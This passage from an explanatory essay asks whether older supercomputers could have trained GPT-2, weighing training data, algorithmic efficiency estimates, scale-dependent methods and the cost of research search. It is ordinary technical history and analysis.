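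Text was scarce for longer. GPT-2's training text filled 40 GB, or 400 of the large disk packs of the 1970s. IBM's speech researchers had an unusually big collection, with about an eightieth as many words. By about 2002 the web held perhaps 1.5 million books' worth of plain text, nearly forty times the amount used to train GPT-2. A laboratory would still have had to pick out the pages worth using. OpenAI did this by following links that users had posted on Reddit, which did not exist until 2005.

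MIT FutureTech argues that the supply of data depended on hardware, because so much text came online only after millions of people could afford computers. If so, a shortage of data before the mid-1990s was partly due to a shortage of computing power, and no laboratory could have solved it by spending more money.

### How far better methods lower the bar

There are now more efficient training recipes than the one OpenAI used in 2019. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to find the fastest way to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips that performs as well as the smallest GPT-2 and is about the same size. The time fell from 45 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Gundlach puts the total gain by 2026 at roughly 30-fold and finds that nearly all of it came from doing less computation, with other software improvements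 adding about 10 per cent.

A 27-fold saving in computation brings the job down to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The Cray-1 would then need 54 years instead of 1,500, and the Cray-2 about four and a half. The fastest machines doubled in speed about every 16 months, so with the new methods one of them could have done the job about six years earlier. The saving may slightly overstate how much the methods help, because contestants tune everything to one target, and Gundlach notes that some of their tricks probably would not work on larger models.

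Karpathy has also matched the full GPT-2. He estimates that OpenAI spent a week and about $43,000 on it, whereas by January 2026 he could beat its average score on 22 tests in three hours for $73, as Willison (2026) reported. That is a 600-fold fall in cost. Byrnes suggests how it might break down:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better-tuned software) × 8 (better text).

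These factors are only his rough guesses. If they are about right, choosing better text saved more than improving the learning method did. Karpathy's chips could have done at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours, which the Earth Simulator could have matched in 25 days at peak speed. But in 2002 nobody had text of that quality ready for training.

The best-known estimate of the general trend comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. They then assumed that each year's better methods work like a larger model and more text:

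effective *N* = *N* × e^(*a* × years), effective *D* = *D* × e^(*b* × years).

Fitting the formula to the data gives *a* and *b*. Computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective computation grows at the rate *a* + *b*, and the computation needed for a given result halves every ln 2 / (*a* + *b*) years. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of about 4.5 to 14 months.

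Ho and colleagues calculate that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. That figure assumes the computation needed halved every 7.5 months, and a slightly slower rate, halving every 8.4 months, gives only 7,400. They also found that extra computation contributed more than better methods, accounting for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement.

If someone could apply a further 22,000-fold saving to GPT-2, the Cray-1's 200,000 years would fall to nine years. Ho and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning. They never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain, and they found no convincing evidence that modern methods can make an extremely small model as good as a much larger one.

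Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation that any model has used to reach a given score, and gets a rate of 60-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is now tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. He accepts that his original method wrongly treated all laboratories as equally good at any date, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

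### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of computation on a small model as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by swapping the newer parts of a small modern transformer for older ones and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the computation.

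Another experiment compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017. The smallest models of each kind had about 2 million parameters, and the largest had between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between model size and text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Together, these changes give a reduction of about 3,400 times, compared with Ho's 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined reduction is only about 20 times.

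Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from making models larger, not from improving the methods. Byrnes gives the example of researchers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models for seven years. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold as the models get larger, Ho's method counts this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms have not changed since the switch.

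A VAX, the usual AI machine of the 1980s, did about a million operations a second, or fewer than 3 × 10¹² in a month. In the experiments, modern methods together had about an eightfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and from there to the scale of 2023 the advantage slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in computation. Extending that trend down to a VAX leaves no advantage. This is a rough extrapolation, since nobody has run the comparison at that size, but it suggests that a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1985 would have found it no better than simpler networks and dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better.

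*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computation than is available. In that case, a laboratory in 1985 would have gained little from all of today's methods until its machines were powerful enough to use them.

The evidence for scale dependence has gaps. Ho notes in Epoch AI's essay that the LSTM results stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate a curve across about five powers of ten. The experiments also did not vary the training text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find settings that make large LSTMs work better, since few people have tried.

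Recent gains in small language models seem to be weak evidence that today's methods could have worked on the old machines. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best models. Among weaker models, the computation that major developers needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. But small models can now learn from text that larger models have written or selected, an advantage nobody had in 1985. They are also small only by recent standards, since even the one that used the least computation took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than GPT-2.

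### Whether anyone could have found them

The training times don't include the search for the method, which takes many more runs, most of which fail. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks trying to improve one part of the training recipe for the smallest GPT-2. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930. The 14,000 chip-hours they used come to roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The Earth Simulator would have needed more than ten years for that, even at peak speed.

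A good researcher would have chosen the experiments more carefully, and the early improvements were larger and easier to find. But some mistakes show up only in big experiments. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and the field followed it until DeepMind published the correction in 2022. Byrnes suggests that the correction took this long because the error did little harm until models became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

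MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware held back ideas as well as results. Its essay notes that in 1948 Claude Shannon described predicting text from the preceding words, and that by 1962 Rosenblatt was discussing deep networks. As Moravec had argued, faster machines would have shown which ideas were worth pursuing. MIT FutureTech also cites Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers were keeping neural networks small.

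This argument is persuasive for the years before about 1990, though Xortran shows that some discoveries needed very little computing. It is less persuasive for the years after 1997, when a few machines could have trained a small GPT-2 and nobody tried. dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could have trained the full GPT-2 in 41 days in late 2005. The laboratory had bought it for nuclear weapons research, and the transformer was not invented until twelve years later.

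dynomight thinks the missing piece was knowing that the effort would pay off. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, engineers understood the physics and could plan a route. In 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what it would cost, or how good they might become, so nobody could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one. Cheaper computers let people take small steps, and each success attracted more researchers and money. In a thought experiment, survivors of a lost civilisation rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10²¹ FLOP of training on huge amounts of text produces a useful language model. dynomight expects that they would get there sooner than we did.

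If that is right, one sentence of knowledge could have replaced years of hardware progress after about 2000, but not in 1976, when the calculation it described would have taken 200,000 years.

These training times don't apply to methods that nobody has found yet. Children learn from much less text than GPT-2 did, but not necessarily with less computation. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does as much computation in twelve days as GPT-2's whole training took. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to need very little computation to go from knowing nothing to general intelligence. Nobody has built such an AI, so McCarthy's claim about 1970s machines remains unproven, but GPT-2's training times do not refute it.
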